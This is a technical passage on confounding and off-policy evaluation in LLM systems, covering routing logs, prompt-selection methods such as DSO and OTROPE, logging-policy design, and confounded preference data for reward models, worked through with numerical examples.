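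Routers may also respond to topic. Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, studied RouteLLM, which chooses between a strong and a weak model. RouteLLM sent requests about harassment and self-harm to the strong model 19 points less often than comparable requests of the same length. Adjusting only for difficulty would not remove such differences.

When people choose the model themselves, their choices also depend on the task. Anthropic found that paying Claude.ai users chose Opus for 55% of computer and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. The gap between occupations was wider, with Opus used for 34% of software developers' tasks and 12% of tutors'. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, the success rate is 40 points lower on hard tasks than on easy ones, and users choose Opus at the higher rate in each pair for hard tasks and the lower rate for easy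 ones. The raw comparison would then understate Opus's success rate relative to other models by 4 points with the first pair and 12 with the second.

Frauen and colleagues list query difficulty, user group and routing strategy as confounders in the logs of agents, systems that carry out a task in several steps. In Anthropic's data, people who had used Claude for at least six months had success rates about 5 points higher than newer users, and about 3 points higher on the same kinds of task. If the longer-term users also prefer a particular model, this difference between user groups will make that model look better than it is.

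In agent logs, difficulty can also change during a task. If an agent calls a stronger model after a failed search has left it with poor information, that model starts from a worse position. Adjusting for the original query does not correct for this, so the analyst must also adjust for what happened before the call.

### A real log of coding agents

*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests (proposed changes to software projects) from five coding agents. Project maintainers accepted 84.0% of routine maintenance changes but only 55.4% of performance improvements. Given this 29-point gap, the type of task looks like a serious confounder.

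However, a variable confounds a comparison only if it also differs between the agents. Fixes made up 41.6% of GitHub Copilot's requests, and new features made up 52.5% of Claude Code's, but maintainers accepted these two types at almost the same rate (66.0% and 66.1%). Maintainers accepted documentation more often, at 82.1%, but its share of requests ranged only from 8.6% to 16.9%, a difference that would shift an agent's overall acceptance rate by a little over 1 point.

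Timing mattered more. Maintainers accepted 77.9% of OpenAI Codex's requests and 61.6% of Devin's, but Devin's records began almost five months earlier. When the comparison is limited to the eleven weeks that all five agents shared, the gap falls from 16.3 to 11.9 points. Devin was weak on bug fixes, where maintainers accepted 45.6% of its requests and 83.0% of Codex's. On tests, Devin led by 64.7% to 59.6%.

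Pinna and colleagues caution that they did not control for users' expertise or the standards of each project. They also kept only requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, which probably removed many simple changes that maintainers accepted without discussion. If some agents made more of these changes than others, the filter would distort the comparison.

### When the measure of difficulty is wrong

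Frauen and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the query and the logged context contain enough information to remove confounding in routing. The company's log illustrates how much can go wrong when that information is insufficient. Suppose the staff could see how difficult each query really was, but the analyst has only a difficulty label that is right 80% of the time, regardless of the prompt and the result. The expected counts are:

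| Label | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy" | 22.4 of 32 (70.0%) | 56 of 68 (82.4%) |
| "Hard" | 35.6 of 68 (52.4%) | 20 of 32 (62.5%) |
| Average of the two rows | 61.2% | 72.4% |

Prompt B now leads in both rows, although A is better on both kinds of query. Half of A's queries labelled "easy" are really hard, compared with 4 of B's 68. Stratifying on the label reduces B's false lead from 18 points to 11, which removes about a quarter of the bias. A comes out ahead only if the label is right more than 94% of the time.

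A larger log would not help, and neither would a doubly robust estimator that uses the same label, because both its score model and its propensities would be wrong.

An analyst who knows how often the label is wrong can recover the true table. Of A's 100 queries, 32 are labeled "easy". If n of the 100 are truly easy, then 0.8n + 0.2(100 − n) = 32, so n = 20. The same calculation for successes gives 18 solved easy queries, as in the original log. This method assumes that the label's errors are unrelated to the prompt and the result, and in a small log it magnifies random variation.

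The same unreliable label would be enough if the staff had chosen prompts using only that label. Among queries with the same label, the choice would then be unrelated to true difficulty, and stratifying by label would give the correct 70% and 62.5%. The correction depends on the analyst having the information that guided the choice. A router's owner can store everything the router reads and adjust for it, even if that information predicts success poorly. But people often know things that the logs don't contain, such as how badly organised a software project is.

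### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Sensitivity analysis shows how much hidden confounding would be needed to overturn a result, though it cannot remove that confounding. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) traces the idea to the 1950s dispute over smoking and lung cancer. Under the Cornfield inequality, a hidden trait could explain the whole association only if it was more common in smokers than in non-smokers by at least the same factor as lung cancer was.

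The E-value is a modern version. If one success rate is R times the other, a hidden factor could explain the difference only if its associations with both the prompt and success can reach a ratio of

E = R + √[R(R − 1)].

After stratifying on the unreliable label, R is 72.4/61.2 = 1.18, and E is 1.65. Easy queries in the log are about twice as likely to succeed as hard ones, so remaining differences in difficulty could plausibly explain B's lead.

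Another approach, the marginal sensitivity model, assumes a limit on how strongly hidden factors influenced assignment. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses it to choose treatments when some confounders are missing from the data. For the company's log, the model would assume that a query's true odds of receiving A differ from the average odds for its label by at most a factor of Λ. If Λ is 1, there is no hidden confounding.

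If a prompt solved a share p of the queries it received with a given label, then under the model it would have solved between 1 − Λ(1 − p) and 1 − (1 − p)/Λ of the queries with that label that went to the other prompt, for the values of p and Λ used here. For example, A solved 70% of its queries labelled "easy", so with Λ = 1.4 it might have solved up to 1 − 0.3/1.4 = 78.6% of the "easy" queries that went to B. With the most favourable values for A and the least favourable for B, A averages 66.3% and B averages 66.2%, so B's lead is no longer secure.

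The analyst cannot estimate Λ from the data and has to judge which values are plausible. A value of 1.4 allows the odds for two queries with the same label to differ by a factor of about 2. By comparison, the odds of using Opus in Anthropic's data were 3.8 times as high for software developers' tasks as for tutors'. In the company's log, the true factor between hard and easy queries was 16. A cautious analyst would conclude that they cannot tell from the log which prompt is better. Frauen and colleagues note that how to adapt sensitivity analysis to evaluating language models is still largely an open question.

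### Randomising a small share of traffic

A randomized experiment can settle the question without anyone measuring difficulty. Suppose the company receives 20,000 queries, half of them easy, and chooses the prompt by coin flip for a random 5% of the queries. Each prompt gets about 500 queries. The true gap is 7.5 points and the measured gap has a standard error of about 3, so B would appear better in fewer than 1 in 100 such experiments.

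The staff's choices solve 67% of queries and the coin flip solves 66.25%, so the experiment would cause about 8 extra failures among 1,000 queries. It would cause more if the existing rule were much better than chance. On RouterBench, *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) reports scores of 0.451 for random choice and 0.654 for its own router, CABS-D, in one of three settings. Sending 5% of CABS-D's traffic to random models instead would lower the average score by about 0.01.

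The experiment also tests any correction applied to the rest of the log. If adjusting with the unreliable label gave estimates of 61% and 72%, but the experiment gave about 70% and 62.5%, the difference would show that the adjustment had failed.

A small experiment is more useful for comparing models' average accuracy than for choosing a model for each query. If 1,000 queries are randomly split among eleven models, each model gets about 91, and its estimated accuracy has a standard error of around 5 percentage points. If the company can grade answers without the user, it can instead run several models on the same stored queries, which makes the comparison more precise.

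Users can undo the randomisation by switching models after a poor answer. The analyst should then compare queries by the model they were first randomly assigned, and count the switch as part of the outcome. Comparing them by the model that gave the final answer would bring the confounding back.

Some routers experiment continuously. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) presents BaRP, a router that learns only from the score and cost of the model it chose, and compares several ways for it to explore. ε-greedy exploration sends a fixed share of queries to random models. LinUCB picks the model with the highest optimistic estimate, so it tries models whose performance is uncertain, but it chooses at random only to break ties. Of these two methods, only ε-greedy therefore produces a log with known, non-zero propensities for every model.

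*OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a router that starts from data with every model's results and can keep learning from live traffic or stay frozen. The owner of a frozen router would have to randomise some traffic to find out whether another model has become the better choice.

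## Learning which prompt to use from the logs of deployed systems

A system that randomises some of its choices leaves a log with known propensities. Off-policy evaluation uses such a log to estimate how a different rule for choosing prompts would have scored, without trying that rule on any user. Researchers call the rule a policy. It gives each prompt t a probability π(t | x) of being used for query x. The logging policy, π₀, produced the log, so its probabilities are the propensities. The target policy, π, is the one under evaluation. From n records, the standard estimate of its average score is

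V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [π(tᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(tᵢ | xᵢ)] Yᵢ.

The ratio in brackets is the importance weight. For a policy that always uses the same prompt, this is ordinary inverse propensity weighting.

Suppose the company considers using prompt A for every hard query and B for every easy one. The log contains 40 successes with A on hard queries and 68 with B on easy ones, each with a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. The estimate is 135 out of 200, or 67.5%. Under the opposite rule, the 18 easy successes with A and the 8 hard ones with B each have a weight of 5, which gives 130 out of 200, or 65%. Both estimates are correct, but the standard error is about 4 points for the first rule and 12 for the second, because the staff's choices matched the first rule on 160 of the 200 queries and the second on only 40.

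### Too many prompts for one log

The problem gets worse as the number of prompts grows. If a system chooses uniformly among 200 prompts, a log of 10,000 records contains only about 50 for each prompt, each with a weight of 200. For a prompt that solves 70% of queries, the estimate has a standard error of about 12 points, or 6.5 if the analyst divides by the sum of the weights. Even with the smaller error, if all 200 prompts solved 70% of queries, the highest estimate would be about 87%.

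A regression that predicts the score from the query and the prompt uses all the records, but it can be biased. Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* that such a log, usually called bandit data, contains the score only for the prompt that the old policy chose. The regression therefore fits best for prompts that the old policy chose often, and has to extrapolate to others that a new policy may prefer.

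This bias differs from confounding because it can arise even when x includes everything that influenced the choice of prompt. If the model has the wrong functional form, more records from the same policy will not correct the bias. Training a new policy on the predictions also risks the winner's curse.

### How DSO shares records among prompts

Kiyohara and colleagues consider a service that writes personalised film descriptions. The context x is a user and a film, and the prompt is a keyword such as "scifi". A language model writes a sentence s about the film, and the user's response, such as a click, is the reward r. The policy is a small neural network with parameters θ, and the language model stays unchanged.

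Training requires the gradient of the policy's value, which is the direction in which to change θ. With importance weights, the estimate is

∇V ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ [π_θ(tᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(tᵢ | xᵢ)] ∇log π_θ(tᵢ | xᵢ) rᵢ.

Each record raises the probability of the logged prompt in proportion to the reward it received. The estimate is unbiased if the old policy gave some probability to every prompt that the new one might use, but it is very noisy when there are a thousand keywords.

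The user sees only the sentence, not the keyword. If "scifi" and "space" lead to nearly the same sentence, a click on one is evidence about the other. The new method, Direct Sentence Off-policy gradient (DSO), therefore compares how often the two policies produce sentences like the logged one:

∇V ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ [π_θ(φ(sᵢ) | xᵢ) / π₀(φ(sᵢ) | xᵢ)] ∇log π_θ(φ(sᵢ) | xᵢ) rᵢ.

Here φ(s) is the neighbourhood of sentence s. A kernel K(s, s′) measures how close two sentences are, and its bandwidth τ sets how quickly closeness falls with the distance between their embeddings. The quantity π(φ(s) | x) is the average closeness of s to the sentences that policy π would produce. In practice, the calculation has four steps:

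1. Train a model to estimate π₀(φ(s) | x), the density of similar sentences under the old policy. This happens only once.
2. For a logged record, draw a prompt from the current policy and have the language model write a sentence s′ with it.
3. Divide the closeness K(sᵢ, s′) by the density from step 1.
4. Push up the log-probability of the drawn prompt in proportion to this ratio times the logged reward.

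A reward logged under one keyword can raise the probability of another. The method needs less user feedback but more runs of the language model.

Suppose the 200 prompts above fall into ten groups of 20, and the prompts in each group produce very similar sentences. Then 1,000 records bear on each prompt instead of 50, and each record's weight falls from 200 to 10. With normalised weights, the standard error drops from 6.5 points to 1.4. But if a prompt's sentences succeed 70% of the time and its group averages 64%, the estimate for that prompt will settle near 64%, however large the log.

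The bandwidth τ controls this trade-off. Kiyohara and colleagues prove that the main part of the bias comes from differences in reward within a neighbourhood, so a small τ keeps the bias low. A large τ reduces the variance, because it averages out differences between the weights of prompts that produce similar sentences. If τ were infinite, all sentences would count as the same and the gradient would be zero. Pooling also relaxes the overlap condition. The old policy doesn't need to have used a particular prompt, as long as it produced similar sentences for the same kind of user and film.

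DSO assumes that there is no unrecorded difficulty. Its propensities depend only on the recorded context, so it can correct for an old policy that chose certain keywords more often for certain known users. If the old policy also depended on something unrecorded, similar sentences would still come from different kinds of users, and pooling them would not remove that difference.

### What the OfflinePrompts experiments found

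Kiyohara and colleagues built a benchmark, OfflinePrompts, with two simulated settings. One represents each user, query, prompt and sentence as a list of five random numbers. The old policy favoured prompts that a preliminary reward model rated highly. The baselines were regression, importance weighting, a doubly robust combination of the two, and POTEC, which first chooses a cluster of prompts and then a prompt within it.

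All the baselines got much worse when there were 500 or more prompts or when the rewards were noisy. With 1,000 prompts, DSO learned a better policy from 500 records than any baseline did from 8,000. The weighted baselines may have struggled partly because Kiyohara and colleagues capped the weights at 200. If 1,000 prompts appear equally often in a log, the correct weight for a policy that always picks one of them is 1,000, so the cap would reduce the policy's estimated value to a fifth. Without a cap, the estimates would be even noisier.

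The simulation also suits DSO. For a given user and query, the reward is a linear function of the sentence's coordinates, so neighbouring sentences always earn similar rewards. This may not hold in real text, where adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while barely changing its embedding.

The other setting uses real language. Mistral-7B wrote descriptions of films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, with 1,000 candidate keywords and a log of 50,000 records. On average across 25 runs, DSO improved on descriptions written without a keyword by five times as much as the other methods did. Results varied widely between runs, and few keywords made much difference. Even policies that learned from feedback on their own choices sometimes achieved almost no improvement. Kiyohara and colleagues based the logging policy on one that had done well, so that the log would contain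 useful rewards.

The rewards came from a model, not from users reading the descriptions. Kiyohara and colleagues added a generated description of each film to the MovieLens data, then trained the model on the ratings, which people had given to the films themselves. The model can learn that a user likes science fiction, but the data don't show whether a particular sentence would make that user click.

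For each user and film, the reward is

r = 10 × [score of the sentence with the keyword − score of the sentence without it],

plus a little random noise. The subtraction removes whatever the user and film contribute to both scores, much as RLPrompt's normalisation removes the difficulty of a query. A real service could not do this from its log, because each user sees only one sentence. Its rewards would still include how much the user likes the film anyway, so the learning problem would be noisier than in the benchmark.

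*Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) takes pooling further and needs no record of the prompts. Its method, PolicyLift, sorts the logged texts into a few types and learns which type suits which context. It then samples texts from the old system until one of the chosen type appears. If that type makes up 5% of the old system's output for a given context, this takes 20 attempts on average. The mix of texts within each type stays the same as in the log, so the type's logged average still applies. Schweisthal and colleagues also assume that the recorded context accounts for all confounding.

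### A health coach with reconstructed propensities

Real systems often don't record their propensities. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, analysed 350 conversation turns between a health-coaching assistant and seven students. The students rated 280 of these turns, in 23 sessions. On each turn, the assistant could search the web, run code, send an email or use no tool, and answer briefly or in detail. These choices take the place of prompts in the analysis.

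Ozolcer and Bae trained classifiers to estimate the probability of each choice from features of the conversation and the user. They multiplied the importance weights for tool and style and capped the product at 50. For an objective score based on tool success and engagement, they used the self-normalised estimator, which divides by the sum of the weights. For satisfaction, they used a doubly robust estimator that also divides by the estimated probability that the user rated the turn, because rated turns may differ from unrated ones.

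The diagnostics were mixed. The cap affected at most 0.29% of the turns, but the estimated probabilities of tool choices were off by about 16 percentage points on average, compared with 5 for style. An error of that size matters most when the probability is low. If the true probability is 0.30 and the estimate is 0.14, the weight rises from 3.3 to 7.1.

A perfectly calibrated propensity estimate can still leave confounding. If the company's log had no difficulty labels, the best estimate of A's propensity would be 0.5 for every query, since A received 100 of the 200 queries. That estimate is perfectly calibrated, but using it gives the misleading raw scores of 58% and 76%.

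Recorded propensities avoid this problem, provided the prompt was actually chosen at random. Suppose the company had assigned A at random with probability 0.2 for easy queries and 0.8 for hard ones, and had stored those probabilities but not the difficulty labels. The weights would still be 5 and 1.25, and the analyst would get the correct estimates of 70% and 62.5% without needing to know why the probabilities differed.

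Always using a tool had the highest combined score, 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), while never using one scored 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198). This ranking depends on Ozolcer and Bae's weighting, which gives extra weight to successful tool use, particularly for users with high health literacy. A policy without tools cannot gain any points on that part. Never using a tool did better on the unweighted objective score (0.328 against 0.229) and slightly better on satisfaction.

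The effect also differed between groups of users. The table shows the estimated change from never using a tool to always using one, with satisfaction measured in standard deviations. Self-efficacy is a person's confidence in their ability to cope with problems.

| Health literacy | Self-efficacy | Objective score | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | +0.575 | −0.107 |
| High | Low | +0.595 | +0.525 |
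| Low | Low | +0.165 | −0.431 |
| Low | High | −0.315 | −1.436 |

On both measures, one policy thus appeared to help users with high literacy and low self-efficacy and to harm those with low literacy and high self-efficacy. Ozolcer and Bae conclude that averages can hide harm to particular groups. The warning is sensible, but with seven people in four groups, at least one row describes a single student. The intervals for the combined score are also probably too narrow, because Ozolcer and Bae resampled sessions rather than people.

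Unrecorded difficulty may be a problem here. Answers that used a tool averaged 4.02 stars, compared with 4.38 for the others, perhaps because harder requests were more likely to need a tool. The classifiers can adjust for difficulty only to the extent that their features capture it. Ozolcer and Bae list the reconstructed propensities among the study's limitations.

### OTROPE: using ratings of an old model to evaluate a new one

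Importance weights are least useful when the language model itself changes. Each possible answer is then a separate action, and its weight is its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. This ratio is the product of the ratios for each token. If the new model gives each token a probability only 1.05 times as high, an answer of 200 tokens has a weight of 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If each probability is 0.95 times as high, the weight is about 0.00004. In most samples nearly all the weights are close to zero, and a rare large one can determine the estimate.

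Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, avoid these ratios. They assume that people have rated n answers from the old model, while N answers from the new model have no ratings. An automatic judge, such as a group of small language models, scores both sets. The estimate of the new model's average rating is

V̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ ĝ(z̃ⱼ) + Σᵢ wᵢ [g(zᵢ) − ĝ(zᵢ)],

where z is a query with its answer, g is the human rating and ĝ is the judge's score. The tilde marks answers from the new model. The first term is the judge's average for the new answers, and the second corrects for the judge's errors on the old ones.

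The method chooses the weights by optimal transport, which rearranges one set of points to match another while moving them as little as possible overall. It converts every query and answer into an embedding and weights the old answers so that they resemble the new ones as closely as possible. In the exact version, each new answer adds 1/N to the weight of the nearest old answer. Xiang and colleagues use a smoothed version that spreads this weight over several neighbours.

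Suppose the judge overrates answers containing code by 10 points and scores the rest correctly. Half of the old answers contain code, but 80% of the new ones do. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), an earlier method that weights all the old answers equally, would subtract 5 points. If the embeddings separate code from other text, OTROPE would subtract the correct 8 points.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on human preferences between pairs of answers. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, in a model's estimated win rate, with five small models as the judge.

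| Model evaluated | Importance weighting | Doubly robust | PPI | OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 41.4 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 4.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.2 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.3 | 12.5 | 13.9 | 10.3 |

OTROPE had the smallest error each time, though for Claude its advantage was small compared with the variation between repetitions (a standard deviation of 7.7 points). Token probabilities were not available, so the importance-weighting and doubly robust methods used ratios estimated by a classifier. With simpler embeddings based on word counts, the doubly robust method matched OTROPE in one of four comparisons and beat it in another.

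OTROPE also assumes that unrecorded difficulty does not distort the comparison between models. Its theory requires both models to receive queries from the same population, and the judge's error to depend only on the embedding. If a router gave easier queries to the new model, OTROPE could at best estimate the new model's average rating on those queries. Comparing that average with the old model's would repeat the company's mistake.

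The randomised experiment that Jin and Syrgkanis propose does allow for such hidden influences. They use only its results to learn how to score an output m for query x:

r*(x, m) = E[Y | x, m, experiment].

A model's value is the average of r* over its rerun outputs. Under Jin and Syrgkanis's assumptions, randomisation ensures that among people with the same query, those who see a given output are no different from the rest. In the ordinary log, these groups may well differ, so conditioning on the output does not remove the bias. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six estimators, ranging from those that don't use the log to those that use only the log, and none was best in every setting.

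### Choosing the propensities before collecting the log

A company that plans to evaluate new policies can design its log for that purpose. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, calculate which propensities give the most precise estimates. The system assigns actions at random with propensities the designer has set, so unrecorded difficulty can affect the choice only through them. As long as nobody overrides the assignment, this removes the confounding, and the evaluation doesn't have to assume there is none.

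When each result is a success or a failure, the best logging policy for a known target π is

π₀(t | x) ∝ π(t | x) √μ(t, x),

where μ(t, x) is the success rate of prompt t on query x. The formula favours prompts that the target uses often, and those that succeed often, because successes with small propensities are what make the estimate unstable. In one example, two actions succeed 90% and 10% of the time, and the target uses the better one for only 10% of cases. The best log uses it for 25%.

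A company rarely knows in advance which policy it will want to evaluate. When there are several candidate policies, Douglas and colleagues replace π(t | x) with the square root of its average squared value across those policies. If the company is equally interested in always using A and always using B, this assigns A to 50.7% of the easy queries and 52.8% of the hard ones, so choosing by coin flip is almost ideal.

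With many actions, the design matters far more. In a simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, the target policy chose among the ten best. A log that concentrated on the ten with the highest estimated success rates was as accurate with 1,000 records as a uniform log with 100,000. In the uniform log, about one record in 1,000 involved an action the target policy would choose.

Concentrating the log requires some knowledge of the success rates, and poor estimates can make the results less precise than running the target policy itself. Douglas and colleagues recommend pulling noisy estimates towards their average before using them. If the designer knows nothing about the success rates or the future target policy, uniform assignment protects best against the worst case.

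Leaving out unpromising actions altogether can reduce the total error when the log is small. However, the log then contains no direct evidence about those actions, and the resulting bias does not shrink as the log grows. These results come from theory and simulation, and Douglas and colleagues have not yet tested them in a live system.

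## Preference data in which the confounding was set by the experimenters

Douglas and colleagues set the propensities themselves to avoid confounding in a log. Experimenters can also add a known amount of it to measure how quickly a reward model gets worse and how much of the damage a correction undoes. The clearest experiments of this kind use preference data, in which people compare answers. These reward models score answers rather than prompts, but the statistical problem is much the same.

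### How a user's aims can bias a reward model

Developers train chat models partly on people's choices between answers. Typically, a user writes a query x, sees two answers y and y′, and picks the better one. A reward model r(x, y) learns to predict these choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry model,

P(y beats y′) = σ[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)],

where σ is the same function as in the Rasch model. Both answers respond to the same query, so its difficulty cancels.

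The user's aims do not cancel out. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar represent them in a causal graph, whose arrows run from causes to effects. The user's objective C affects the query, because people ask about what matters to them. The query affects the answers, and the objective, query and answers all affect the rewards that the user privately assigns to the answers. Those rewards determine which answer the user chooses. A medical expert, for example, may ask about niche topics and also like answers full of jargon. If someone else assigns the queries at random, the arrow from C to the query disappears, and C is no longer a confounder.

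Suppose half of a service's users want helpful answers and half want harmless ones, and the second group writes 90% of the queries that ask for something dangerous. On such a query, 80% of the first group would choose compliance over a refusal, but only 10% of the second group would. In the log, compliance will be chosen on 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 10 = 17% of these queries. If all users judged them, the figure would be 45%.

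### Three reward models for two objectives

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built a similar situation from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The first group mostly asked for assistance, while the second tried to provoke harmful answers. An extended version of the dataset adds synthetic labels for which answer would have won under the other objective. This let them choose the share of comparisons in which the type of query matched the user's objective:

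ρ = P(type of query = objective).

At ρ = 1, every comparison is matched, as in the original data. At ρ = 0.5, the type of query is fully random. The experimenters made six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, each with a different ρ, and trained three reward models on each set. All three start from an embedding of the query and answer.

- The base model adds the objective to the embedding as one more input, and a single network calculates the reward.
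- The multihead model first condenses the embedding into 512 numbers without using the objective. It then has a separate small network, or head, for each objective, which turns these numbers into a reward.
- The adversarial model adds a third network to the multihead design, an adversary that predicts the objective from the 512 numbers.

The adversary learns to lower its own prediction error, L_adv, while the rest of the model learns to lower

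L_reward − λ L_adv,

where L_reward is the error in predicting users' choices and λ is 1. The rest of the model therefore gains when the adversary fails. This pressure should remove whatever identifies the type of query from the 512 numbers, and keep whatever explains the choices.

All three models receive the user's objective, so the confounder is observed. Raising ρ mainly weakens overlap, because the training data then contain fewer users judging the other group's type of query. The experiment does not test what happens when the objective is hidden, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge is usually the case.

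### Accuracy as the confounding grows

The table shows how often each model picked the right answer on new comparisons where the type of query did not fit the objective.

| ρ | Mismatched comparisons in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15,000 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 0.6 | 12,000 | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% |
| 0.7 | 9,000 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 0.8 | 6,000 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
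| 0.9 | 3,000 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

Up to ρ = 0.9, the adversarial model beats the base model by 3.0 to 4.6 points, but this lead combines the effects of two changes that behave quite differently.

The separate heads help most when there is no confounding (ρ = 0.5), where they add 2.9 points. At ρ = 0.9, they add only 0.4. On matched comparisons, they add 3.7 to 5.7 points at every ρ. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar take the multihead results as evidence that this design resists misleading correlations, but the pattern suggests that the design is simply better in general. In the base model, the objective is one number beside the thousands in the embedding, so the network may make little use of it.

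The adversary's contribution grows with the confounding. It adds less than 1 point at ρ = 0.5 and 0.6, 1.7 points at 0.7, and about 2.7 at 0.8 and 0.9. A correction that removes confounding should show this pattern. The small gain at ρ = 0.5 must have another source, because the text contains no information about the objective at that level.

At ρ = 1, the adversary makes results slightly worse. No user in the training data judged the other group's type of query, so the data contain no evidence about those preferences, and changing the network cannot make up for that. The adversary may also remove useful information, because whether a query asks for something dangerous helps determine whether a compliant answer is harmless, but at ρ = 1 it also reveals the objective.

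Even at ρ = 0.5, the adversarial model scores 66.3% on matched comparisons and 63.7% on mismatched ones, a gap that confounding cannot explain. The mismatched labels are synthetic and may be noisier or harder to predict, so the fall within each column is better evidence of confounding's effect than the difference between matched and mismatched scores.

### How many randomised queries the adversary is worth

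In the same table, the adversarial model scores 58.9% at ρ = 0.9, and the multihead model, which has no adversary, scores 58.6% at ρ = 0.8. Adding the adversary at ρ = 0.9 therefore helps about as much as lowering ρ to 0.8, which doubles the mismatched comparisons from 3,000 to 6,000.

Suppose users on their own would write only matched queries, but a company assigns a fifth of the queries at random. Half of the assigned queries will be mismatched by chance, so ρ falls from 1 to 0.9. The multihead model then gains 2.5 points on mismatched comparisons, and the adversarial model gains 5.4. The adversary is useless without some randomised data, but it increases the gain from whatever randomised data there are.

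When the total number of comparisons is fixed, randomising leaves fewer matched ones, so the adversarial model's accuracy on matched comparisons falls from 68.4% at ρ = 1 to 66.3% at ρ = 0.5. Its accuracy on mismatched comparisons rises by 10.2 points.

### When two good qualities usually occur together

In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied a correlation within the answers. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers on several qualities, and defined the reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following. The reward model received only the texts and which answer had won. The hardest test used pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

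| Correlation in training | Ordinary test pairs | Pairs in which the qualities conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The ordinary test pairs have the same correlation as the training data, and accuracy on them hardly changes. A developer who tested only on held-out data from the same source would miss most of the damage. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the third row is the realistic one.

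Only pairs in which the two qualities favor different responses show how much each quality counts. If the differences in the two qualities follow a normal distribution, these conflicting pairs make up 50% of the data when their correlation is 0, 30% when it is 0.6, and 14% when it is 0.9. An adversary that removed either quality would make matters worse, because both affect the reward. The direct remedy is to collect more conflicting pairs.

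### Causal Preference Optimization

An earlier paper, *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024), focuses on the data used to train a language model to write texts that readers rate highly. Each record contains a reader's rating of a text. These records can be misleading when readers choose what to read. For example, people who use hate speech are more likely to engage with it and to rate it highly.

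Their method, Causal Preference Optimization (unrelated to Causal Prompt Optimization), learns from experiments that assign texts to readers at random. It trains the language model f to maximise

V̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ [P_f(sᵢ) / P_R(sᵢ)] yᵢ,

where yᵢ is the rating of text sᵢ, P_f(sᵢ) is the probability that f would write that text, and P_R(sᵢ) is the probability that the experiment would show it to a reader. This is the importance-weighted estimate from off-policy evaluation, with whole texts in place of prompts.

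The doubly robust version adds an outcome model g(s), which predicts a text's rating:

V̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ [P_f(sᵢ) / P_R(sᵢ)] [yᵢ − g(sᵢ)] + (1/m) Σⱼ [P_f(s̃ⱼ) / P₀(s̃ⱼ)] g(s̃ⱼ).

The tilde marks texts that a fixed language model wrote with probability P₀. These texts need no ratings, so m can be large. The first sum uses the randomised ratings to correct the outcome model's errors. A third method, the outcome-only method, keeps only the second sum, so it lacks this correction.

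### An outcome model trained on negated ratings

Lin and colleagues tested confounding with data from an experiment on the Hong Kong protests of 2019–20. Its designers assembled short texts from randomly chosen arguments, and each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much the United States should support the protesters. Lin and colleagues reversed the sign of every rating, so that 60 became −60, and trained outcome models on the reversed ratings. The doubly robust method still used the original ratings from the randomised experiment in its first sum.

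In theory, those ratings are enough. If the texts that f writes would receive an average rating of 60 and the outcome model predicts −60 for all of them, the first sum averages 120 and the second −60, which add up to the correct 60. But the estimate is noisy, because the errors in the first sum are twice as large as the ratings.

The experimenters trained each method with the clean outcome model and with the negated one, then had GPT-4 choose the more convincing text in 600 pairs. Plain weighting has no outcome model, so for that method they compared two separately trained copies.

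| Method | Wins for the clean version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 54.6% | 50.6% to 58.6% |
| Doubly robust | 45.6% | 41.6% to 49.6% |
| Weighting only | 50.5% | 46.5% to 54.5% |

With the negated outcome model, the outcome-only method got worse, as expected, but the doubly robust method improved, which the theory does not predict. Lin and colleagues leave this result to future work. The intervals account for chance variation in the 600 pairs but not in training. If chance in training produced the doubly robust method's 4.4-point improvement, it could also have produced the outcome-only method's 4.6-point decline. The judgements were also noisy. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, human judges agreed with each other at 0.17 and with GPT-4 at 0.22.

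The doubly robust method also had little advantage to lose on these data. With a clean outcome model, its texts won only 47.7% of 2,000 comparisons against a model trained on the texts without the ratings. Plain weighting beat the doubly robust version in 55.9% of comparisons. The outcome model was a simple regression that predicted these ratings poorly, so it probably added more noise than information. The doubly robust version did better on comments that readers had marked as hateful or not, winning 56.0% of comparisons against the outcome-only method.

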